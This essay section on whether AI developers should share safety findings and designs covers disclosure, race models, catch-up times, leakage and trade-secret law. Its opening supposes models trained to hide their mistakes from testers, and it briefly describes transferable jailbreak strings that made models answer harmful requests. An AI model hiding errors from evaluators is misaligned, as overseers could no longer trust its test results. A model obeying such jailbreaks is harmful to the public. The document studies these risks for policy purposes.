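Keeping safety research secret can also cause harm. Frontier developers train their models in similar ways, so a fault in one company's model is likely to appear in others. Suppose a developer discovers that a common training step teaches models to hide their mistakes from testers. If the developer fixes its own model and tells nobody, its rivals will keep releasing models with the fault, and their customers will rely on incorrect test results. If a rival's model then causes a serious accident, the first developer's customers may be harmed too.

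Outside researchers have shown that one weakness can affect models from several companies. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, used public models to find strings of text that made those models answer harmful requests. The same strings often worked on commercial models whose weights the researchers had never seen. The researchers warned the companies before publishing. If one of those companies had found the attack first and kept it secret, the others would have stayed exposed for longer.

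A developer has reasons besides fear of misuse to keep its research private. A safety finding may embarrass it or give evidence to someone who wants to sue. A more reliable model also sells better, so a developer that publishes its method of preventing errors gives away a commercial advantage. It can be hard for outsiders to tell which reason applies, because in each case they see only that the developer has published nothing.

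Often the developer can publish the finding without the design. It can describe the fault, the test that revealed it and how often it appeared, and leave out the architecture and the training recipe. Other developers can then run the test on their own models. This should satisfy people who want disclosure for the sake of safety, and it gives a reckless company little help in building a stronger system. OpenAI described a similar approach in its 2018 Charter, where it said it expected safety and security concerns to make it publish less research but to make sharing safety research more important.

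If the finding is a method of attack, the developer can tell other developers first and publish once they have had time to fix their systems, as researchers commonly do with faults in ordinary software. A weakness that nobody knows how to fix is harder to handle, because publishing it helps attackers more than anyone else.

Sometimes a developer cannot separate the safety finding from the design. Reinforcement learning from human feedback makes a model more likely to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, but it also makes the model much more useful. Keeping the method secret would have denied rival developers a way to make their models safer, but publishing it also helped them build better products. The same problem arises if a new architecture makes a model's reasoning easier for people to check. Other developers need the architecture to get that benefit, and outsiders need to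 see it to fully test the developer's claim.

In those cases the developer has to weigh the gain in safety against the gain in capability. A method that makes models much safer and only slightly more capable is a good candidate for publication, especially if rivals are about to release systems without it. If the gain in capability is large, the developer could share the method confidentially with other careful developers and independent researchers. That is still private access, but the developer would choose recipients for their ability to make AI safer and wouldn't require them to buy a stake in the company.

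## How much risk a design adds in the hands of a well-funded actor

A company with large data centres and a strong research staff can do more with a design than almost any other recipient, but it is also more likely to discover the method without help. A developer adds little risk by explaining a method the company would have found a month later, but may add a great deal if the company would have needed two years.

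### Shevlane and Dafoe's framework

*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) offers a way to judge whether publishing AI research does more to help people misuse it or to help people prevent misuse. Shevlane and Dafoe wrote it after OpenAI delayed releasing the larger versions of GPT-2, its 2019 language model, because people might use them to mass-produce fake news and reviews. Critics replied that malicious people could easily build their own model and that defenders needed a model to study. Shevlane and Dafoe thought these arguments came from computer security and might not hold for AI.

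In Shevlane and Dafoe's framework, how much research helps people who might misuse it depends on whether they could understand and apply the knowledge, and whether they would have discovered it or got it from one another anyway. The people who gain most are in a "Goldilocks zone", able to use the knowledge but not to discover it.

The same two questions apply to defenders. It also matters how many people would work on a defence, whether a good one exists and how hard it would be to spread. A software company can often fix a flaw within weeks and send the fix to its customers automatically. But criminals have also used AI to imitate a chief executive's voice on the telephone, and a software update can't change people's habit of recognising each other by voice. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publication would make security worse in a significant fraction of AI cases.

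They recommend assessing each form of disclosure separately, because each helps different people. Weights are most useful to people who can't afford to train a model, and code is most useful to people with less skill. A scientific insight helps highly capable people who would otherwise have narrowly failed to find it.

### One private recipient

When a developer shows a design to one company in confidence, there is little defensive benefit because outside defenders learn nothing from it. The recipient might use the design defensively, for example to detect fake accounts on a social network it runs, but most investors and acquirers want to build or sell something.

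Whether the recipient can apply the design is also easy to answer if it has ample computing power and engineers. The harder questions are whether it would have found the method anyway and whether it would use the method carefully. Shevlane and Dafoe's main framework covers deliberate misuse, but an appendix extends it to people who are negligent or put other goals ahead of safety. This extension matters for funders and buyers because a respectable company is much more likely to be hasty than to be the unscrupulous builder described in Sutskever's 2016 email.

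How much a wealthy recipient gains from seeing an unpublished design depends on its researchers. A leading AI laboratory would probably find a routine improvement by itself, so it gains little from seeing one, but it gains much more from an idea that only a handful of people could have had. A wealthy company that is new to AI may gain from both, because it can hire engineers to implement a design long before it could develop one itself.

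Shevlane and Dafoe reject the argument that withholding research from publication makes no difference because somebody else will publish something similar. They ask researchers to consider what decision they would want the whole field to make. The same reasoning applies to developers who share a design privately because they expect the recipient to see a similar one elsewhere. If five developers each show an investor their methods because they expect the other four to do so, the investor gets all five sets of methods.

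### A formula for the added risk

A developer can turn these questions into a rough estimate with four quantities:

- q is the chance that the recipient builds a system from the design without adequate safeguards.
- T is the counterfactual lead, the number of months by which the design brings that system forward.
- k is the chance, in each of those months, that the carelessly built system causes serious harm.
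- L is the risk from onward leakage, meaning harm by anyone who gets the design through the recipient.

If the recipient is careless, the chance that nothing goes wrong for T months is (1 − k)^T. The chance of harm is therefore 1 − (1 − k)^T, which is close to k × T when both are small. Multiplying by q and adding L gives

added risk ≈ q × k × T + L.

In an invented example, an investor has a 20% chance of building carelessly (q = 0.2), and a careless system has a 0.5% chance of causing serious harm each month. If the design gives the investor a 6-month lead, the added risk is 0.2 × 0.005 × 6, or 0.6%, not counting leakage. An 18-month lead raises it to 1.8%. Without the approximation, the figures would be 0.59% and 1.73%.

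A design adds risk only during the months of lead it gives the recipient, because the recipient would later have built the same system and posed the same danger anyway. If the recipient would never have found the method, T is the time until somebody develops a defence or a regulator steps in. That could take many years, in which case the approximation would overstate the risk.

The formula also gives every month of the lead the same weight, though the first months may be more dangerous because nobody else has a comparable system and defenders have had no time to prepare.

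Basing q on a typical company can easily make it too low. In *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions*, a review written for AI laboratories, Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues point out that even if 90% of the groups trying to build AGI are careful, the other 10% may be the most likely to scale up and release powerful models. Similarly, the investor that insists most strongly on seeing a training method may be the one most eager to use it.

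### What the recipient's money might buy

Refusing to share a design can also add risk, if the developer would have spent the recipient's money on safety. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the developer's own system has a 5% chance of causing serious harm, and that another year of safety work, paid for by the recipient, would cut this to 4%. Sharing the design then reduces total risk if the recipient's access to it adds less than 1 percentage point.

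| Chance that the recipient is careless (q) | Added risk with a 6-month lead | Added risk with an 18-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.15% | 0.45% |
| 20% | 0.6% | 1.8% |
| 40% | 1.2% | 3.6% |

These figures use k = 0.5% and leave out leakage. If the recipient has a 20% chance of being careless (q = 20%), the break-even lead is 10 months. The developer should therefore withhold the design when the lead is 18 months and share it when the lead is 6 months, provided that leakage adds less than 0.4 percentage points. Sharing is acceptable even at 18 months if q is 5%, but too risky at 6 months if q is 40%.

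The monthly chance of harm, k, is the hardest number to estimate, since nobody has seen such a system cause a catastrophe. But it may matter less to the decision than the other numbers, because it scales the risk and the benefit equally. If advanced AI is five times safer than the developer assumed, the risk added by an 18-month lead falls from 1.8% to 0.36%, but the benefit of the safety work also falls, from 1 percentage point to 0.2, so sharing still does more harm than good. Neither T, the length of the lead, nor q cancels out this way, so if the recipient's character is reasonably well known, the answer depends mostly on T.

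The developer also has to ask what it would do without this recipient's money. If another funder would pay for 80% of the safety work after seeing only test results, the first recipient's money reduces risk by 0.2 points, not 1. Sharing the design for a 6-month lead would then be a mistake. A developer short of cash can easily overlook the second funder, or assume that all the money it receives would go to safety when some would go to building a stronger system.

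Waiting can help too, since a developer that holds back a design can still share it later, as Wasil and colleagues point out. If others will discover a method in 18 months whatever the developer does, sharing it after 6 months gives the investor a lead of only 12 months, which lowers the added risk from 1.8% to 1.2%. But the investor may not wait, and the developer may need the money now.

### The race model

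The developer has so far been assumed to take the same care whoever sees the design, but it may become less careful if it sees a rival catching up. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses a simple mathematical model to show how this could happen.

In the model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. A team with e = 0 values a rival's success as much as its own, while one with e = 1 considers it as bad as a disaster.

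Suppose every team's capability is public knowledge, enmity is 1 and the leader is ahead by 0.3. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.5, the second team could win by dropping nearly all its precautions. To prevent this, the leader lowers its own safety level to 0.3, which leaves a 70% chance of disaster. In general, the leader chooses a safety level equal to its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. If a shared design narrowed the lead from 0.3 to 0.1, the leader would cut its safety level to 0.1 and the chance of disaster would rise to 90%, even if the second team never built anything.

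Armstrong and colleagues also compared what teams do when they know more or less about one another. With two teams, enmity of 1 and μ = 2, their formulas give these results:

| What each team knows | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, including its own | 0% |
| Only its own capability | 33% |
| Both teams' capabilities | 42% |

A team that knows nothing about capabilities gains too little from cutting precautions to make it worthwhile. If it knows only its own strength, it takes risks when it is weak, but a weak team seldom wins. If both teams know that they are close, the leader has to cut its precautions however strong it is. Halving the enmity to 0.5 lowers the last two figures to 19% and 23%. When enmity is low and skill matters little compared with risk-taking, it is sometimes safer for teams to know each other's capabilities than only their own.

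A rival that sees a design learns the method and how far the developer has got. From test results it learns only the developer's progress, but in this model even that can be harmful. A rich company that wasn't in the race may enter it after seeing a design. With a third team, the 42% in the example rises to 53%.

An acquisition is different because it turns two competing teams into one. Armstrong and colleagues recommend mergers for this reason, and also suggest that teams could build trust by sharing technologies or discoveries. In their model, sharing can therefore be safer than secrecy if reduced enmity between teams lowers risk by more than the intensified race raises it.

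The results depend on the strong assumptions that the first AI decides everything, the team with the highest score always wins, every precaution reduces speed, and each team responds optimally to the others. The model leaves out courts, regulators and customers who might punish a careless company. It also treats a team's capability as fixed, so applying it to a shared design means comparing the race before and after the recipient has learned the method.

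Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, relaxed the assumption that the highest score always wins. In their model of two states, the weaker one can win by luck. They found that revealing both sides' capabilities can make the race safer, because states that learn they are far apart in capability compete less, though states that learn they are close compete harder and cut precautions. On balance, public information was more dangerous than private information only when a small lead made victory very likely. A developer that expects luck to play a large part in who reaches AGI first therefore has less reason to fear telling rivals about its progress.

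In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, another model of rival states, a moderately hostile laggard uses a risky technology only if it draws level with the leader, so a design that closed the gap could remove its reason for waiting. *The IAEA Solution* instead describes a pact in which the leader shares some discoveries and the laggard agrees not to pursue a dangerous kind of technology. The pact needs no court to enforce it because both sides do better by keeping it. A developer could try offering a rival investor less dangerous methods in return for similar restraint, though a company might be harder to monitor than a state.

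*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested how people behave in such races. Participants played in pairs, and each player repeatedly chose safe or unsafe development. The unsafe choice paid more and moved a player 1.5 steps forward instead of 1, but it raised the player's chance of a setback after winning or tying. Each game lasted at least five rounds, and every extra round had a 20% chance of being the last.

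The two researchers expected players to be more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but found no significant difference. In a later, exploratory analysis of 338 participants, players tended to choose the unsafe option more often after their opponent had done so, and also when they were behind. The evidence that being behind mattered was weaker, as the effect only just reached statistical significance in one version of the analysis and missed it in another.

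If companies behave like these players, a company that receives a design might take fewer risks because it is no longer so far behind, while the developer might take more because its lead has shrunk. But the players risked only their own winnings in a short game, whereas a company's decisions involve many people and may affect the public.

### How quickly others catch up

The best evidence for T comes from cases in which other developers matched an advance without seeing the original design. OpenAI's o1, first released in September 2024, is a useful case because OpenAI kept its training method secret. On 20 January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open reasoning model. Interconnects' *DeepSeek R1's recipe to replicate o1 and the future of reasoning LMs* calls R1 a true replication of o1, and *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) describes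 the two models' performance as comparable.

That suggests a lead of about four months. The true lead may be slightly longer, because R1 did not fully catch up on WeirdML, a machine-learning benchmark, according to *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* DeepSeek might also have saved time by training on rival models' answers. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* reported that DeepSeek's researchers say R1's success did not depend on this. If they are right, the case is better evidence about independent discovery.

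In May 2026, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, measured more systematically how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, it took the best open model and looked for the most recent date on which the leading closed model was not significantly better on Epoch AI's capability index, which combines many benchmarks. The average lag was four months, or six if the open model had to score strictly higher than the closed one. An earlier Epoch AI study, covering January 2023 to October 2025, found a lag of three months.

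Other estimates are similar. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser and promotes open models, put the gap at 4.4 months using data on the length of tasks AI models can complete, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. The UK's AI Security Institute looked at cyberattack skills, which bear more directly on harm, and found that open models were four to seven months behind closed ones, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025. The institute warned that defenders now have less time to prepare for new kinds of attack, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*.

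The choice of benchmark can still change the estimate of T a great deal. According to HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？*, the engineer Sebastian Raschka found that most open models were two to six months behind when they came out. He put Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model only 71 days behind, but on WeirdML that model was the first to match GPT-4, more than a year after GPT-4's release. A developer that relies on one benchmark could be wrong about T by many months.

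These studies compare what models can do and don't directly measure how long a recipient would need to discover a particular unpublished design. A rival can match a model's scores with more computing power, better data or a different method, without ever discovering the one the developer is hiding. This often makes no difference to misuse risk, because a system can be just as dangerous if it was built another way. But the average lag is a poor guide when an unusual method makes possible something nobody else can do.

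The studies also measure the gap from a closed model's release. By then its developer may have known the method for months, and everyone can see that the idea works. Epoch AI warns that its estimate probably understates the gap, partly because leading companies don't always release their best models. If a developer shows an investor a new method six months before using it in a product, and rivals need another four months to match it, the investor has a 10-month lead, which is the break-even point in the earlier example.

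Other considerations suggest a shorter T. The gap between leading closed and open models comes from many methods and from differences in computing power and data, so a single design probably accounts for only part of it. A large American technology company may also be closer to the frontier than the best open developer. Four to six months therefore seems a reasonable first guess for a strong laboratory working on a method already visible in a product. That could be far too low for a rich newcomer, or for a method outsiders have never seen at work.

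### The pace of algorithmic progress

A developer can also estimate T from the size of the improvement. If better algorithms still halve the computing needed every eight months, as in the estimate for 2012 to 2023, a method that cuts it by 40% equals about six months of general progress, and one that cuts it by 90% equals about 27 months. If progress is actually half as fast, these leads double to about 12 months and more than four years. The pace of progress therefore affects the decision, because other people make up for the missing method sooner when the whole field improves quickly.

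Published rates can be hard to compare because they measure different things. According to *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), the cost of training a model as good as GPT-4 has been falling by a factor of about four each year, through both cheaper chips and better algorithms. If better algorithms halve the compute needed every eight months, they account for a factor of about 2.8 a year. That leaves about 1.4 for chips, equivalent to their value for money doubling every two years, so the two estimates are roughly consistent. A developer that attributed the whole factor of four to algorithms would overestimate how quickly its secrets lose value.

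A recipient without the 40% saving can get the same result by spending $167 million on a training run instead of $100 million. A very rich company may pay the difference, so the design would save it money but give it almost no lead. Spending more is a less practical substitute for a method that cuts computing by 90%, because a frontier training run at ten times the usual cost might exceed even that company's resources. If a method produces a new ability, there may be no amount of computing that could replace it.

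A company with plenty of hardware can still lack important methods, as the release of DeepSeek's V3 model in December 2024 showed. Meta's Llama 3 70B and its later versions used about twice as much computing power as V3 but did significantly worse on benchmarks. Epoch AI attributes the difference to algorithmic progress, including architectural innovations that Llama lacked. Meta had trained the first version months earlier, which explains some of the gap.

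A deeper disagreement concerns where better algorithms come from. Barnett and Scher list as an open question how much algorithmic progress depends on computing power for experiments. If it depends heavily on computing power, a rich recipient will probably find a method soon on its own, so a developer gains little by hiding it from that recipient, though hiding it from a poorer one could still be useful. If progress depends more on rare insights, even the richest recipient may take a long time to find the method.

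Barnett and Scher also raise the possibility of a "software only intelligence explosion", in which AI systems automate most AI research and improve rapidly without better chips. Algorithmic secrets could then become very important. A recipient that got a key method three months early might use it to speed up its own research and widen its lead. The simple formula would then understate the risk, because it assumes that the lead ends once the recipient would have found the method anyway.

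### Assessing recipients and protecting designs

Developers have published little about how they would assess the risk a design adds in the hands of a well-funded actor. OpenAI's Charter gave no test for whether a rival project was "value-aligned" or "safety-conscious". Conjecture's rules control who sees a design but include no estimate of what those people might build with it. OpenAI's rule on investors with stakes in rivals concerns commercial conflicts.

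Wasil and colleagues, who are outside researchers, recommend a more formal procedure in which laboratories complete a questionnaire about catastrophic risks before they publish research or share a model, and a board drawn from their safety and security teams reviews the decision. They also propose storing findings in private, time-stamped repositories, which would let researchers prove they had an idea first without releasing it.

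Laboratories could use the same procedures for funders and buyers. The board could write down its estimates of q and T before anyone discusses a price, and later compare its estimate of T with how long other companies took to find the method. Over several deals, it would learn whether its estimates tended to be too high or too low. A board of safety and security staff would also have less reason than the people raising money to give a convenient answer.

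Even for model weights, developers' public security commitments vary. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, some developers have committed to protecting their weights against cybercrime groups and insiders, while others have made no public security commitments. As of December 2025, there was no confirmed public case of model weights being stolen, although there had been other security breaches at leading AI companies.

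A promise to protect weights may not cover training methods, research code or experimental results. Barnett and Scher treat the security of algorithmic secrets as a separate and probably more neglected problem. An investor who wants to know whether a company's safety framework protects its designs should check whether it names these materials. The framework should also cover deliberate sharing, because rules against theft don't limit what the company's own executives can show a buyer.

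Developers would also need to decide which secrets matter most. Barnett and Scher suggest ranking them by how much computing each one saves. A company is best placed to do this because it knows its own secrets, but they think outsiders could begin the work and may have better incentives to be impartial. With such a ranking, a company negotiating with a funder could discuss minor improvements freely but let only its own staff see the few methods that would give a rival a long lead.

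## Whether restrictions hold after a design has been shared

Limits on the use of a design protect the public only if they still hold months or years after the recipient has seen it. They can fail if the recipient uses the design for something the contract forbids, or if one of its staff leaks it or takes it to a new job. They can also fail if the recipient changes owners or a government demands what it knows about the design. A developer can sue over some of these failures, but only if it finds out about them.

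### Microsoft's GPT-4 test in India

In late 2022 Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 on some Bing users in India without approval from the joint safety board that it and OpenAI had set up to approve such releases. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, described the test to The New York Times in June 2024, though he knew only second-hand that the approval was missing. Microsoft at first denied that the Indian tests had used any OpenAI model, but later said that small tests had included results from an early version of the model that became GPT-4, and that the board had not reviewed them beforehand.

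The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that nobody mentioned the test at a six-hour OpenAI board meeting, and that the independent directors learned of it by chance when an employee stopped one of them in a corridor afterwards. International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* reports that the 2026 trial of Musk's lawsuit ended without a finding on the matter because the judge adopted the jury's verdict that Musk had sued too late.

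Nobody has shown that the test harmed anyone. But requiring approval before release is one of the strongest limits a contract can contain, and Microsoft could ignore that requirement because it already had the model on its own computers. OpenAI had a chance to notice because its staff knew the model and the public was using it. If Microsoft had instead trained a new model with OpenAI's methods, the joint board might not have known there was a model to approve.

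### What a developer must prove in court

If a recipient breaks a promise, the developer can sue for breach of contract. In the United States, it can also sue under the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016. It then has to show that it had a trade secret and that the defendant misappropriated it, either by acquiring it improperly or by disclosing or using it without permission. A recipient that saw a design under an NDA acquired it properly, so the developer will usually have to prove that the recipient disclosed or used it without permission.

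Musk's company xAI sued OpenAI, accusing it of hiring xAI staff to obtain xAI's secrets. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the suit at its first stage in February 2026 because xAI had described no misconduct by OpenAI and only pointed to eight employees who left for OpenAI at around the same time, according to Blumberg, in *OpenAI's feud with Musk's xAI carries on*. She refused xAI's request for six months to look for evidence, but allowed it to file a new complaint.

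Mondaq's *File First, Pay Later* explains that xAI's case came to depend on a presentation that one of its engineers, Xuechen Li, gave to OpenAI during recruitment. In it he allegedly disclosed xAI's reinforcement learning and post-training techniques for Grok 4. Judge Lin dismissed the suit again on 15 June and did not let xAI amend it. She found that xAI had not shown OpenAI's staff knew they were hearing trade secrets. Even if Li had shown them a slide marked "confidential", they might have thought the word referred to the recruitment process. She also held that a company must actively seek out a secret, disclose it or use it to misappropriate it, and that merely receiving it is not enough.

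If an investor's adviser volunteered a developer's design to a competitor that only listened, the developer might have a claim against the adviser but none against the competitor.

In July xAI gave notice that it would appeal, and OpenAI asked the court to make xAI pay $1,041,859.90 of OpenAI's legal fees. xAI has separately sued a former engineer who had intended to join OpenAI, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code* (2026).

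Apple sued OpenAI on 10 July over hardware secrets. It alleges that a former engineer kept a company laptop, got into Apple's network through a login fault after he left, and downloaded dozens of confidential files while working for OpenAI. It also alleges that OpenAI's hardware chief asked job candidates to bring parts and prototypes to interviews. Apple has not yet had to prove any of this, and OpenAI says it has no interest in other companies' trade secrets. Most of Apple's evidence concerns files and physical objects, whereas someone who remembers a training method leaves no download record.

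A developer that shared its design under an NDA would start with a stronger case than xAI. It could use the signed agreement and the data room's log to show that the recipient saw the design and knew it was secret, but it would still have to show what the recipient did with it.

### Why misuse of a training method is hard to detect

Because the xAI case ended early, the court never had to consider how xAI could prove that OpenAI had used its secrets. The law firm Beck Reed Riden, in its commentary *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation*, expects this to be among the hardest questions in such cases.

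A company trains its models inside its own data centres, and outsiders see only the finished product. If the product suddenly improves, the company may have used the developer's method, bought more computing power, found better data, or made the same discovery itself, as DeepSeek's researchers apparently did within about four months of o1. A recipient can also benefit without copying anything. If the developer's notes show that four of five approaches fail, the recipient's engineers can go straight to the fifth and write their own code.

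The recipient's experiment logs, code and internal messages might show whether it used the design. In a US lawsuit, the developer can demand them during discovery, when each side has to hand over relevant documents. But a court will normally allow this only if the complaint already makes misuse plausible, so the developer may need other evidence of use first.

A contract can reduce this problem by letting an independent auditor inspect the recipient's training code and compare it with the design. Any limit on the size of training runs, such as the compute thresholds in OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft, needs a similar inspection, because the developer can't otherwise tell how large the runs are. A large recipient may refuse, since the auditor would also see the recipient's own secrets.

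The law is also a weaker deterrent when misuse is hard to detect. The company in the earlier example could save $40 million by using a start-up's training method without paying. For wilful misappropriation, a US court can award damages plus up to twice that amount, so if it set damages at $40 million, the company could owe $120 million. But if the start-up has only a 10% chance of discovering and proving the misuse, the expected penalty is $12 million, well below the saving. Leaving aside legal fees and embarrassment, the company would expect to lose by cheating only if that chance exceeded one in three.

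### Why damages come too late for a safety harm

A developer that wins its case can recover its own losses, the recipient's unjust gains or a reasonable royalty. This money goes to the developer, while most of the people harmed by a dangerous system would not be parties to the contract. Those people could sue separately, but a company that caused a catastrophe might be unable to pay them.

Courts can also order a recipient to stop, sometimes before trial. This is more useful for safety, but only if the developer discovers the misuse in time. xAI sued OpenAI in September 2025, and the trial court issued its final dismissal about nine months later. A strong rival may need only four to six months to catch up with a new method, so a recipient could use up its whole lead while the parties were still arguing over the complaint. Blumberg notes that any remedy in Apple's case could take months or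 years.

A developer worried about safety therefore gets more protection from terms that apply before anything goes wrong. For example, it can share one method at a time and test whatever the recipient builds before sharing the next.

### How leakage grows with the number of recipients

A design can also get out through a recipient that never meant to misuse it. The calculation that Conjecture made for its staff works for recipients too. If n recipients see a design and each has an independent chance p of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak is

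1 − (1 − p)^n.

With 30 recipients and a 2% chance each, this is 1 − 0.98^30, or about 45%.

| Recipients | 1% chance each | 2% chance each | 5% chance each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5% | 10% | 23% |
| 10 | 10% | 18% | 40% |
| 30 | 26% | 45% | 79% |
| 100 | 63% | 87% | 99% |

To keep the total risk of a leak below 10% with 30 recipients, a developer would need each recipient's chance of leaking to be less than about 0.35%. Showing the design to only five people would probably be easier.

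The risk also grows with time. If each recipient has a 2% chance of leaking the design in any one year, five recipients over five years make 25 such chances, and the total risk is about 40%. An NDA that expires after two years gives no protection in the other three.

Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, applies the same concern to governments, advising the British and American AI safety institutes on what to share with similar institutes abroad. The paper warns that every additional recipient makes a leak more likely. It puts algorithmic secrets and detailed knowledge of how a company develops its models in the same class as model weights. It recommends against sharing these with the whole network of institutes by default, though some might be shared with a trusted ally.

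The formula assumes that leaks by different recipients are independent, which is often wrong. If all 30 recipients read the design in the same data room, a single break-in could expose it however careful they are. In the extreme case where a shared system is the only source of risk and has a 2% chance of failing, the chance of a leak is 2%, not the 45% the formula gives. The developer should then spend money on securing the data room before it tries to limit the number of recipients.

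A long list can also make each person on it less careful. Someone who is one of 30 people who know a secret may feel less responsible for it, and knows that the developer would struggle to trace a leak. The true chance of a leak might then be higher than the formula gives.

Some recipients are also more likely to leak than others. Suppose 29 recipients each have a 1% chance of leaking and one has a 30% chance. The average is still about 2%, and the chance of at least one leak is about 48%. Leaving out the careless recipient lowers that chance to about 25%. If the developer can tell which recipient is careless, checking recipients individually can reduce the risk more than making all of them sign a slightly stricter agreement.

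### Departing staff and licence-and-hire deals

Staff who leave a recipient take what they know with them. California, where many AI companies are based, does not enforce contracts that stop employees from joining a competitor, and since 2024 it has required employers to tell their staff so. A company can still forbid former employees to use its secrets, but these are hard to separate from an engineer's general skill. In 2020 Apple won a case on the principle that a company may hire someone who remembers a competitor's methods, if it does nothing else wrong. Companies often turn to trade-secret law because they cannot stop people leaving. According to Mondaq, plaintiffs filed a record 1,552 federal trade-secret cases in 2025, about 20% more than the year before.

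In a licence-and-hire deal, a large company acquires a whole team's know-how at once. These deals became common in AI in 2024. The prices below come mostly from press reports.

| Deal | Date | Who moved | Reported price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and Inflection | March 2024 | Two co-founders and most of the staff | $650 million |
| Amazon and Adept | June 2024 | The chief executive and about two-thirds of the staff | $330 million |
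| Google and Character.AI | August 2024 | Both founders and about 30 researchers | $2.7 billion |
| Google and Windsurf | July 2025 | The chief executive and much of the research team | $2.4 billion |
| Nvidia and Groq | December 2025 | The founder and other senior staff | $20 billion |

Inflection and Character.AI made chatbots, Adept made software agents, and Groq designed chips for running AI models. Each start-up survived as a company and gave the buyer a non-exclusive licence. Noam Shazeer, one of Character.AI's founders, had helped to invent the transformer at Google before he left in 2021, so Google was partly paying to regain expertise it had lost.

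If a start-up agrees to a deal that moves its staff to a much larger company, it can't easily complain that the buyer took its secrets. But other companies may have shown the start-up their designs in confidence. Their agreements bind the start-up, which may have few engineers left. The people who read the designs may still have a duty to keep them secret, but they now work for the buyer, which never signed those agreements.

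A change-of-control clause may not help if another company hires a start-up's engineers or licenses its technology, because the start-up's ownership has not changed. A developer sharing a design could write the clause to cover these deals too, so that the start-up's permission to use the design ends if named engineers leave or the start-up licenses most of its technology to someone else.

In September 2024 the UK's competition regulator decided that Microsoft's arrangement with Inflection counted as a merger, although it was not structured as one, because Microsoft had acquired a team and its know-how. The regulator then cleared the deal.

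### New owners

DeepMind's conditions weakened after its sale to Google, and SpaceX's purchase of Cursor led OpenAI to reconsider its contract with Cursor. A recipient can also come under a competitor's influence without a full sale. In June 2025 Meta paid about $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, a company that prepared training data for several leading developers, and hired its chief executive. Google, Scale's largest customer, reportedly planned to stop using Scale because the data a developer orders can reveal what the developer is working on.

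Google could stop sending Scale new work, but Scale's staff still knew about the old work. Meta's stake was just under half, so a clause that covered only majority purchases would not have applied. A developer can set a lower threshold or require the recipient to report any large investment by a competitor before it closes.

### Government demands

An NDA usually lets the recipient disclose information when the law requires it. In 2024, for example, the FTC ordered five companies to hand over internal documents about their partnerships. Government lawyers are unlikely to build an AI system from what they read, but each demand adds people and computers through which a design could leak.

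A contract between two companies cannot override a law that requires public disclosure. A California law, for example, makes AI companies publish certain information about the data they use to train their models. xAI has asked the courts to block it, but the judges hearing its appeal in November 2026 seemed sceptical of the challenge, according to *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law* (Atkins, 2026). The disclosures required by a law of this kind reveal much less than a training recipe would.

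A recipient in another country may face stronger government demands to hand over a design. Chinese law, for example, requires organisations to support the state's intelligence work, so a developer that shows a design to a company in China can't rely on an agreement under Californian law to keep it from the Chinese government.

### Export rules, secrecy orders and investment review

Governments also restrict transfers, sometimes in ways a private contract could not. Under US export rules, showing controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country. Even a conversation or a look at a screen can count as an export. A developer meeting an investor therefore has to consider the nationality of everyone present as well as where the investor is based.

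Many AI designs fall outside these rules. The rules do not cover published information, and the US government has concentrated on chips and, for a time, model weights. In January 2025 it issued a rule that would have required licences to export the weights of the most powerful closed models, but it abandoned the rule in May, before companies had to comply. The rule did not cover training methods as such.

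The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets the US government order an inventor to keep an invention secret if publishing a patent on it would harm national security. An order lasts up to a year, and the government can renew it. The Act does little to keep unpublished AI designs secret, because a developer that wants to hide a training method is unlikely to apply for a patent on it.

Foreign-investment review is more relevant to funders and buyers. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) can block foreign purchases of American companies or attach conditions to them. A 2018 law also lets it review some smaller investments in companies with critical technology, including those that give the investor access to non-public technical information. *The Meta-Manus deal* (Zhou, 2026) adds that the United States has restricted some American investments in Chinese AI since January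 2025, partly because investors can provide know-how as well as money.

### China's review of Meta's purchase of Manus

China ordered Meta to give up the AI company Manus after Meta had already bought it. Meta had announced the deal, worth about $2 billion, in December 2025. Manus makes an AI agent that carries out tasks with little human help. Its founding team was Chinese, but it had moved its headquarters to Singapore and cut most of its staff in China.

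China's commerce ministry began reviewing Meta's acquisition of Manus in January 2026. One issue was whether a team and its operational know-how could count as a technology export, according to The Next Web's *China orders Meta to unwind its $2 billion acquisition of Manus*. Two of Manus's leaders reportedly learned at a meeting in Beijing that they could not leave China during the review (UDN, *大陸發改委禁止外資收購Manus 要求撤銷交易*). On 27 April, China's economic planning agency prohibited the deal and ordered the companies to undo it.

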